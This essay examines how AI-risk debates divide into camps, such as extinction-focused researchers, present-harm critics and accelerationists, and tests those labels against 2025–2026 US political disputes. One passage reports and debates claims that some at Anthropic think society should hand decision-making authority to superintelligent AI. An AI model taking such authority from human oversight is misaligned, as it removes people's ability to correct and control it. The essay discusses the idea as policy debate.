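On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it, for reasons that are hard to reconcile.

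Anyone who divides the debate into doomers and optimists has to put LeCun and Mitchell in the same camp, although they disagreed with each other and Mitchell was hardly optimistic about AI. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, though not from language models, and that engineers would solve the safety problems along the way. Mitchell thought that neither language models nor LeCun's approach would produce human-level AI in the foreseeable future, and that people should worry about disinformation and lost jobs. LeCun's plan for making human-level AI safe was irrelevant if Mitchell was right, and her main reason for dismissing the danger depended on his being wrong.

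The debate makes more sense with three camps. The table gives the usual answers of each to three questions.

| Question | People who fear extinction | Present-harm critics | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI need much stricter rules? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should extinction be a priority now? | Yes | No | No |
| Could something like AGI arrive within a few years? | Yes | No | Yes |

Each camp is outnumbered on one question. A newcomer who hears only the second question discussed will think LeCun and Mitchell are allies, and will be confused when they disagree about the third. Their partnership didn't mean that either had changed sides or was arguing in bad faith.

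Three camps still leave some people out, especially executives such as Sam Altman, who say AI could be catastrophic and build it anyway. The third camp is also hard to name. Some people use "realists" or "pragmatists", but both names suggest that everyone else is unrealistic. Some versions of the scheme define this camp by its worry about powerful people misusing AI, which puts critics of American technology companies in the same group as people who mainly fear China. Mitchell has since said that existential risk is possible but a lower priority than other problems, a milder view than she defended on stage.

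The speakers also kept straying from the motion. It set no date, so a threat that arrived in 2100 would have counted, yet they spent much of their time on the next 20 years and on the limits of language models. They moved back and forth between whether a threat exists and what governments should do about it, although someone can think a problem is serious and still oppose a particular law. Mitchell argued that merely discussing extinction was a harmful distraction. That claim about priorities partly depends on whether the threat is real, which was the question under debate, since a danger with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would deserve a lot of attention.

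Another confusion was over whether to count the work people will do to prevent a disaster when judging the threat. LeCun suggested that AI poses no existential threat because engineers will make it safe. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to accept that there was a threat so that somebody would make AI safe. Similarly, people who live below a well-kept dam can reasonably say it is no threat to them, while the engineer who inspects it has to think of it as one, even though they might agree on the chance that it will burst.

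Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against it, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners even though nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The vote can't show which of their two arguments changed people's minds.

### Two stereotypes and what is wrong with them

Bristow and colleagues give the fullest account of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" when they mean the stereotypes, and advise readers short of time to skip past the stereotypes to the debunking.

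The stereotypical Ethics researcher cares about inequality, bias and badly treated workers, thinks these problems have social causes, regards recent AI as overhyped and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical Alignment researcher is an effective altruist who cares about extinction, thinks the problem is technical, believes the hype and thinks competition and geopolitics partly dictate what developers do.

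Bristow and colleagues then list each side's complaints. People in Ethics accuse Alignment of inventing probabilities and of being a closed circle of well-off, highly educated white men who mistake their own fears for humanity's. Many people in Ethics struggled for years to get funding or a hearing for their work on biased algorithms, and some suffered professionally for it. They then watched companies that had ignored them take up the subject of extinction. People in Alignment complain that critics call them fearmongers or a religious sect instead of answering their arguments. They worry that fixing bias while ignoring loss of control is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They too say that people have suffered socially and professionally for raising sincere concerns.

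Some of the disagreements between camps are real, and the most basic is probably over how likely AI is to escape human control. Each side's view of that likelihood affects how urgent it thinks the problem is, how much money it thinks the problem should get and which laws it would consider proportionate. It also affects trust, since anyone who thinks the danger is practically zero will find it hard to believe that intelligent people sincerely fear it.

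The two sides also differ in their values. Alignment researchers tend to aim at protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the Ethics camp gives priority to those who are worst off now. Even if they agreed on every probability, they might still choose differently between slightly reducing a danger to everyone and ending a grave injustice to a few. They also disagree about what developers can achieve. The Ethics camp thinks the problems are social, which usually makes them harder to solve, but is more confident that developers can do something about them.

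The overlap is just as important. Both groups think companies rarely take responsibility for AI seriously, and they blame competition and weak accountability. They support many of the same policies and fear that mistakes built into AI today will be hard to undo later. Many people, including open-source developers and security specialists, fit neither stereotype.

Drawing on research on conflict, Bristow and colleagues also warn that people in strongly sorted groups find it easier to stereotype opponents and harder to hear anyone in between. Where sorting is weak, some people can act as "surprising validators", people one side trusts when they say the other side has a point. For example, a campaigner against biased policing who also fears losing control of AI can explain that fear to colleagues who would ignore Eliezer Yudkowsky. If everyone has to pick a side, the campaigner will probably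 stop talking about one of the two problems.

The warning relies on comparisons with climate change and COVID-19, where partisan division hampered the response, rather than on evidence that the same has happened among AI researchers. In the shorter published version of their paper, Bristow and colleagues say the lessons also apply to the dispute between accelerationists and people who want caution. That dispute seems more likely to follow party lines because it is about regulation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, wrote in March that AI had not yet become a strongly polarizing issue. By September, polls found large gaps between American Democrats and Republicans.

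### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Random pairing would have given about 50%, since the two fields are of similar size.

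But 51% of authors in this network had work that matched keywords from both sides, and the headline figure doesn't seem to count them as a separate group. It follows exactly from the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if there are only two groups, so the calculation must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. The study may therefore have missed many of the people who cross the divide.

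Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the network as a whole. The fields do seem to work mostly separately, though that is weak evidence of hostility, since heart specialists don't often write papers with skin specialists either.

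### Judging a claim by who makes it

People can easily avoid an argument by discussing the person making it. Flux discusses why, with AI, "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that warning of a hypothetical threat costs AI companies less than fixing the harm they already do. This is a version of the profiteer charge, and it can't explain why a retired professor gives the same warning.

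Émile P. Torres makes a similar argument based on where the camps' ideas came from. According to Häggström, Torres thinks AI safety and accelerationism both grew out of the TESCREAL ideologies, and that even people who now call for a slowdown can't be trusted because they would join the race to superintelligence once they believed they had solved alignment. Häggström used to find this absurd but now sees some evidence for it, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept racing. This history may well help us predict what these people will do, but not whether engineers will be able to switch off a superintelligent machine.

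A stereotype can also affect how people quote each other. Geoffrey Hinton said that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that those problems were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Torres and Timnit Gebru of quoting only the first part, which makes Hinton sound as if he doesn't care about discrimination.

Häggström then does something similar himself, though more politely. He suggests that AI ethicists dismiss extinction partly because they have made so many jokes about *The Terminator*, and partly because people who see society as a conflict between the privileged and the marginalised struggle to understand a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this speculative and says he turned to psychology because the ethicists' arguments were so weak. But his example of a weak argument comes from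 a debate in which he was arguing for the other side.

### What other conflicts suggest

Researchers have studied how people misjudge their opponents in disputes unrelated to AI. An earlier team found that each side in a conflict tends to say it is motivated by love for its own members and the other side by hatred. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, tested whether feeling threatened strengthens this bias. They asked Americans to rate how much empathy, compassion and kindness, or dislike, hatred and disdain, motivated a party during conflict. Each person rated either their own party or the opposing one. In their first study, in December 2018, they kept answers from 635 Democrats and Republicans.

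People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but they didn't think any better of their own. Feeling threatened could have made them more hostile, or people who already disliked the other party could have been quicker to feel threatened. Hughes and Stewart also left out participants whose ideology didn't match their party, such as extremely liberal Republicans, but they say this didn't change the results.

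People also tend to overestimate how hostile their opponents are. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research in which large majorities of both Jews and Arabs opposed violence, but each group greatly underestimated the other's opposition. Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel became more opposed to violence when researchers told them how strongly the other group opposed it.

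This could apply to AI. Safety researchers may believe they act out of concern for humanity and that their critics are after status, while the critics may believe they are defending vulnerable people from apologists for big companies. Each group may also feel that the other threatens its funding. But the AI dispute is far milder than the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and many of the people involved have friends on the other side. Misunderstanding also wasn't the main problem in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

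### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics who put present harms first often say that AI safety, in a phrase Häggström quotes, "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". If legislators and foundations spend their limited time and money on a danger that may never arrive, they have less left for people whom algorithms are already harming. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial and quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

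Häggström, who says he mostly sympathizes with the safety side, replies that this treats attention as a fixed sum. Suppose foundations spend $100 million on the dangers of AI, half on safety and half on ethics. If the total stays the same and safety's share grows to $60 million, ethics loses $10 million. But if alarm about extinction raises the total to $130 million and safety gets $70 million, ethics gains $10 million, even though its share has fallen. We would need evidence to know which of these happened.

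He also thinks the quarrel is more one-sided than Aaronson's remark suggests. Safety researchers sometimes say that extinction matters more than bias, but he almost never hears them object to work on bias. Nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet come from people in AI ethics.

Two early studies that Häggström cites support him, though neither is conclusive. One tracked several measures of interest in AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that attention and resources grew substantially during the rest of the year. But ChatGPT had made every AI topic more prominent, so interest in ethics might have grown even faster without the letters. In the other, an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety were more supportive of addressing the problems that AI ethicists study.

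Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to read like the *New York Times*, so that the writing style was the same for every group. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

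The table shows how people who read about existential threats differed from the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
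| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Could be due to chance, after correction for the number of tests.

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck.

Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harms. In the last row of Study 2, however, immediate harms seemed less important to people who had just read about extinction. Critics would predict this effect, and it only just missed the corrected significance threshold, but it did not appear again in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

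This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about governments and foundations. Participants could give every danger a high score, whereas an official with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. Participants also read only five headlines, not several years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, reaches much the same view and says the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make well-documented harms harder to see.

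Evidence about institutions is mostly indirect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises, one of which is that talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws about future AI. It finds the argument "largely unsupported", because attention to current harms has held steady or grown. As with the 2023 figures, this doesn't show how much that attention would have grown without the talk of extinction. Roytburg and Miller say that a major international report on AI safety largely neglected bias and fairness, but also that UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't deal with long-term catastrophe. If each document reflects its writers' interests, these omissions look more like a division of labour than one subject crowding out the other.

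Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting support, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

Dismissive wording can annoy even people who welcome a finding. When Hoes announced the results online, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding, which supported its position, but called the phrase "beyond obnoxious".

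### Would a different word help?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether words such as "doomer" or "decel" change how people judge an argument. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes fairly close, but it varied how articles described AI systems rather than people. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading articles that described an AI system in either human or mechanical terms. Another group read articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI.

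Researchers could test the effect of these labels directly and at little cost. They could show everyone the same paragraph in favour of testing AI models before release, but tell each reader that it came from either an "AI doomer", an "AI safety researcher" or a "computer scientist". If readers found it less convincing from a doomer, they would be judging it partly by the label rather than the argument. The researchers could also ask what else readers thought the writer believed, to see whether "doomer" made them assume that the writer expected everyone to die.

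Without such a test, it is hard to know how much the words matter. Some people who are given these labels think social media would divide them into tribes whatever anyone called them. Critics who would happily stop using "doomer" complain that there is no agreed replacement, since "AI safety" now includes many people who don't want to stop AI development.

### The case for keeping labels

Labels save time, especially for newcomers. A newcomer who knows that LeCun and Mitchell belong to different camps can follow their debate far better than one who knows only that both voted no. Bristow and colleagues want to discourage thinking in two camps, but they need the words "Ethics" and "Alignment" on nearly every page to explain why.

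A good label can also draw attention to an assumption. Calling someone an accelerationist raises the question of what they think would be lost by delaying AI, and a reader who notices that Dario Amodei fits several camps will want to know which of his beliefs put him in each. Labels help in this way only if people go on to ask these questions, because they stop learning about a person once they assume the label has told them what that person believes.

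People also need names to organise. Without one, a student worried about loss of control might never find the conferences, jobs and funders that make up the AI safety community, and outsiders would find it harder to hold that community to account for what its members do. This is a reason to use names that groups choose for themselves, but it gives little support to "alarmist" or "profiteer", which nobody would choose.

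### Attempts to talk across the divide

The Berkman Klein Center held its 2025 discussion because it thought accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics too often "speak past one another". The centre promised to explore where their goals might unexpectedly align, but its event page gives no measure of whether the speakers or the audience understood the other camps better afterwards. The audience at the Munk debate did vote, but only on the motion, and the format rewarded winning.

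More practical proposals would give people something to do together. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests in which a model has to both resist attempts to get round its safeguards and treat different groups of people fairly. They think safety researchers' methods for looking inside models could help find the source of a bias, and that ethicists' experience of involving the public could help decide which human values a model should follow. Bristow and colleagues suggest giving different dangers to different teams within one organisation, so that work can begin before people agree on priorities. They also ask people to say publicly when the other side is right.

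Häggström still accepts the longtermist case for AI safety but no longer likes to use it in public, because talk of people who might live in a million years makes the problem sound less urgent. He would rather say that AI could kill everyone alive, perhaps within years. This argument might reassure critics who object to weighing hypothetical people against real ones, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

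The best-measured results come from outside the AI debate. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, researchers brought Leavers and Remainers into contact and recorded how each group felt about the other and how it thought the other felt in return. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* reports that hostility fell, but only in the short term. Something similar could work for AI. Researchers could ask safety specialists what share of AI ethicists think loss of control deserves any research, ask the ethicists what share of safety specialists care about bias, and then show both groups the real figures.

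## Do the camps predict who sides with whom?

If the camps are useful, knowing someone's camp should help predict whose side they take. Party, employer and industry also predict this and are easier to look up than a person's views on AI, so a camp label is worth using only if it predicts better than they do. In six disputes between July 2025 and November 2026, people had to take sides in public by voting, signing, giving money or speaking up.

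Party alone predicts US Congress members' stances on AI fairly well. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted about 255 members by what they had said or proposed about AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Guessing "positive" for all 118 Republicans and "critical" for all 134 Democrats would have been right about 65% of the time, compared with at most about 41% for guessing "positive" for everyone.

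Those figures reflect objections from the members' offices. NOTUS first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but moved them after staff complained that the label was too simple.

Party looks less important in another count. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rates every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. NOTUS gave each member a single overall verdict and left out those who had said little, which may explain part of the difference between the two counts. But NOTUS also found a wide gap between the parties on regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the scorecard.

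### The vote on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to their main budget bill. Going by the labels, accelerationists should have supported it because it would remove obstacles to development. Alarmists and governance advocates should have opposed it, since Congress had passed few AI laws of its own. Profiteers should have supported it if their companies wanted fewer rules.

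This works well for the people who lobbied. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and that White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also wanted it. *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) reports that Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman did too. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so his company's interests were a better guide to his position than his stated fears.

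Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment to remove the moratorium. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, and a Tennessee Republican, Marsha Blackburn (Erie News Now, *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*). Cantwell wanted states to be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes, and Markey said the vote showed Congress would not sell out children and local communities to enrich technology billionaires. Blackburn thought Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before stopping states from acting (MeriTalk). Other Republicans valued their states' existing AI laws or feared the moratorium would put internet grants at risk (Axios, 2025).

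None of these reasons has much to do with superintelligence or the pace of AI research. Party was also a poor predictor, since a party-line vote would have kept the moratorium by 53 to 47. On the same day, the Senate passed the rest of the budget bill 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. All but three senators voted with their party on that bill. The moratorium divided Republicans because their support for business conflicted with their support for the states.

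The 99–1 vote also exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a weaker version before abandoning the deal. If she had stuck to the deal, the vote might have been close.

### The statement against superintelligence

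On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it, according to the text reproduced by the Center for AI Safety. If the camps predict who sides with whom, alarmists should have signed and accelerationists refused. Governance advocates should have been divided, because a ban goes well beyond testing or liability. Profiteers should not have signed if their companies hoped to build superintelligence.

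Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the call for a ban, as expected. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures in a later newsletter, and none of the prominent names it lists is a well-known accelerationist. Political party would have been little help in predicting who signed, since the signatories included Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Employer didn't predict the signatures well either, because researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed even though some of their employers were trying to build what the call would ban.

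The labels predict best here, but part of their success is circular. People get called alarmists for signing statements like this one, so the label counts as a prediction only if it rests on earlier evidence. Hinton and Bengio clearly meet that condition because they had been warning about extinction since 2023. Bannon is a harder case because most schemes would have classified him by his politics, if at all.

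We can't infer much from a missing signature either. Altman and Dario Amodei, who both signed the 2023 statement, are not among the prominent signatories of the statement calling for a ban. They may have disagreed with a ban or thought it would damage their companies. Most of the others who didn't sign had probably never seen that statement.

### Conservatives against conservatives

The moratorium and the statement both divided American conservatives into politicians and investors close to the technology industry, such as Cruz and Sacks, and populists who distrust it, such as Bannon and Missouri senator Josh Hawley.

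The four camps predict the first side well. Most people on it want light regulation, so they fit "accelerationist", and critics would call some of them profiteers. The populists fit "governance advocate" or "alarmist" only after they have taken a position. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley has joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. "Governance advocate" describes both men accurately, but it could not have predicted which Republicans would join Blumenthal. Republicans' attitudes to large technology companies would have been a better guide, and Justen uses them to separate the Tech Right from the MAGA base.

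The populists are still a small minority of their party in Congress. NOTUS put fewer than 15% of Republicans in its critical group, and the only Republican office that asked for a different label wanted a more positive one. Party is therefore still a good first guess at where a Republican stands if we know nothing else about them.

The camps also don't help much in predicting how Democrats divide. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group that wants to compromise with Republicans and another that wants sweeping regulation, but both are governance advocates.

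### The election money

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates or plan its spending with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

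If the labels predict who sides with whom, accelerationists should fund the first network, alarmists and governance advocates should fund the second, and profiteers should fund whichever helps their business. The largest donors fit this well. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Amodei gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit connected with Public First, on condition that none of it went towards elections.

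But a list of companies would have predicted the donors about as well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, and Andreessen is an investor in OpenAI. Public First depends heavily on funding from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Since the donors' beliefs and business interests favor the same side, it is impossible to tell from the donations which mattered more. A reader who relied on AFP's description of OpenAI as a "cautious" company would have expected something different from its president.

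Party was a poor guide to where the money went, because each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs | $79 million | 68 House and Senate seats, as of 5 November 2026 |
| Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million | Contests to choose each party's candidates |
| Both networks, Alex Bores | $21.3 million | For and against one candidate in New York |
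| Leading the Future, general election | About $10 million | Mostly safe seats |
| Leading the Future, money left | Just over $20 million | From about $100 million at its launch in August 2025 |

A larger figure of $250 million, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), also circulated after the election. It includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

The most expensive contest was a June Democratic primary involving Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. (These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total for the race.) Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

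After that, both networks became more careful. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where two linked committees put $4.8 million into the race on the side of the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. Stan reports that most Republicans in the closest races lost whichever network supported them, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. The candidates' party therefore predicted these results better than their AI donors' views did.

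### Data centres and the AI populists

On the same day as the congressional elections, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The four camps do little to predict this result. Accelerationists and anyone who profits from data centres would probably support them. Alarmists might welcome a limit on computing power, but they have no special reason to care about electricity bills. Governance advocates could take either side.

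Many of the opponents worried about costs. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 77% of Americans feared data centres would make electricity more expensive (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). In the same poll, 57% opposed having a data centre in their own community and 14% were comfortable with it. A Gallup survey in May put local opposition at about 70%.

Party predicted politicians' views on data centres much better than voters' views. Members of Congress disagreed along party lines, while polls reported by NOTUS found that most Republican and most Democratic voters opposed having a data centre nearby. Living close to a proposed site may predict voters' views better than party does, but these polls don't compare people who live near one with people who don't.

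Jasmine Sun's term "AI populists", for people who see AI as a way for corporate elites to gain power, describes these opponents better than any of the four labels. She described them in June, five months before the ballots, so she deserves some credit for predicting the result. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has sponsored a moratorium on data centres, is probably the best-known example on the left. He has said AI isn't inherently bad and that what matters is who controls it. That puts him close to the present-harm critics, another group that four-camp schemes often omit, although he also wants to ban superintelligence. Hawley shares much of Sanders's distrust of technology companies but very little of his politics.

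Newsweek argues that support for the industry also hurt Republicans at the polls, because 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had booster scores. This is weak evidence because Newsweek doesn't give the share of boosters among those who won. If 70% of House Republicans were boosters, roughly the share NOTUS found positive about AI, a random group of 15 House Republicans would include 13 or more boosters about one time in eight.

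Being a booster also didn't stop politicians from responding to voters. Jon Husted, an Ohio senator with a booster score, sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for the power lines and other equipment that data centres need. He lost to Sherrod Brown, who attacked him over tax breaks for the same industry.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 several AI executives argued about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Going by the labels, one would have expected alarmists to be the most determined to keep people in charge, and governance advocates to side with them and insist on democratic oversight. One would have expected accelerationists to object less to handing over power, and profiteers to say whatever made their products more acceptable.

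Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported almost the opposite. Unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic said some employees there had come to believe that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills connected this view with Amodei, whom AFP lists as a doomer. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research teams and give orders to people, and described a possible economy in which AI would distribute resources. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

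Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote without naming Anthropic that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman, who also didn't name Anthropic, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will" to AI. Castro reports that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said the Axios report blurred the two. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control without changing what they built. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

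Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks but pointed to other essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight. His denial is compatible with most of what Axios quoted, since a person can want AI to make many medical or driving decisions and still want elected governments to decide where it may do so. An economy in which AI distributes resources is harder to reconcile with his denial because that comes close to governing, though Amodei described it as one possible future and suggested that the system might follow human values.

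The labels fail whether Mills or Amodei is right. If Mills is right, a supposed doomer leads the company most open to giving AI authority. If Amodei is right, he and his rivals hardly disagree, although the labels predict that they would.

This is because P(doom) measures how likely someone thinks disaster is, while the question of whether to hand over decisions is mostly about what to do if things go well. Someone may be terrified of a superintelligence with the wrong goals but trust one with the right goals more than any government. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, told Axios that many people in AI safety circles expect a handover, but that only some of them think it would be good.

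Company rivalry explains the quarrel somewhat better, since Wang and Altman both compete with Anthropic. Mills also reports that some AI leaders feared talk of a handover would add to the public backlash, which gave them a commercial reason to object. But Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, even though he leads AI at Microsoft, another competitor (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

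### Scoring the six cases

| Case | How well the four labels predicted sides | What predicted as well or better |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state laws | Mixed: well for most lobbyists, poorly for senators | States' existing laws and interests |
| Statement against superintelligence | Well, apart from populists such as Bannon | Neither party nor employer |
| Conservative split | Poorly for the populists | Attitude to large technology companies |
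| Election money | Well for the largest donors | Company ties |
| Data centres | Poorly, with no camp for AI populists | Party for Congress, and probably local costs for voters |
| Handing decisions to AI | Poorly | Company rivalry, with one exception |

We can't tell how often the labels work from two good results, one mixed and three poor ones. Journalists write more about surprising alliances than expected ones, and rarely report that Andreessen opposes another regulation, so the best-known cases probably make the labels look worse than they are. Even if the six cases were a random sample, two clear successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

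The last column of the table uses a different predictor for almost every case, and a predictor that works better than the camps is easy to find once the result is known. A fair comparison would test the camps against one predictor chosen in advance and used for every case.

### A fairer test

Researchers could run such a test on the Congress that meets in January 2027. They would assign every member to a camp, using only statements made before the first vote. They would then predict every recorded vote on AI twice, first from party alone and then from party and camp.

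Some of the data needed to test whether camps predict votes already exists. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the new Congress who have made statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Claude graded the statements, and Amram checked nearly all the senators' grades but fewer of those for the House. Newsweek's scorecard would be less suitable for a fair test because, as *Media Monitor* (2026) explains, it already draws on votes and bill sponsorships.

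The researchers could judge the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that a member votes yes, and y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. Suppose party alone gives each senator in a group a 60% chance of supporting a bill, and adding their camp raises this to 80%. The score improves from 0.16 to 0.04 for each senator who votes yes and worsens from 0.36 to 0.64 for each who votes no, so adding the camp would help only if more than 70% of the group voted yes.

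A near-unanimous vote like the one on the moratorium would add very little to such a test. Members of Congress also follow their leaders and copy one another, so a single vote by 100 senators is much weaker evidence than 100 independent decisions. The researchers would need many votes, preferably including some that divided each party.

Donations could help separate the influence of people's beliefs from that of their employer. American campaign records usually list a donor's employer, and White's *Election results* tracks AI money by network and recipient. Researchers could compare people at the same company, such as OpenAI employees who had warned about extinction and those who had called such warnings exaggerated. If the first group gave more to Public First and the second to Leading the Future, their camps would explain a difference that their shared employer could not.

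Researchers could make a similar comparison using signatures if they knew who had been given the chance to sign. Organisers could make this much easier by keeping a list of everyone they invited, including those who declined.
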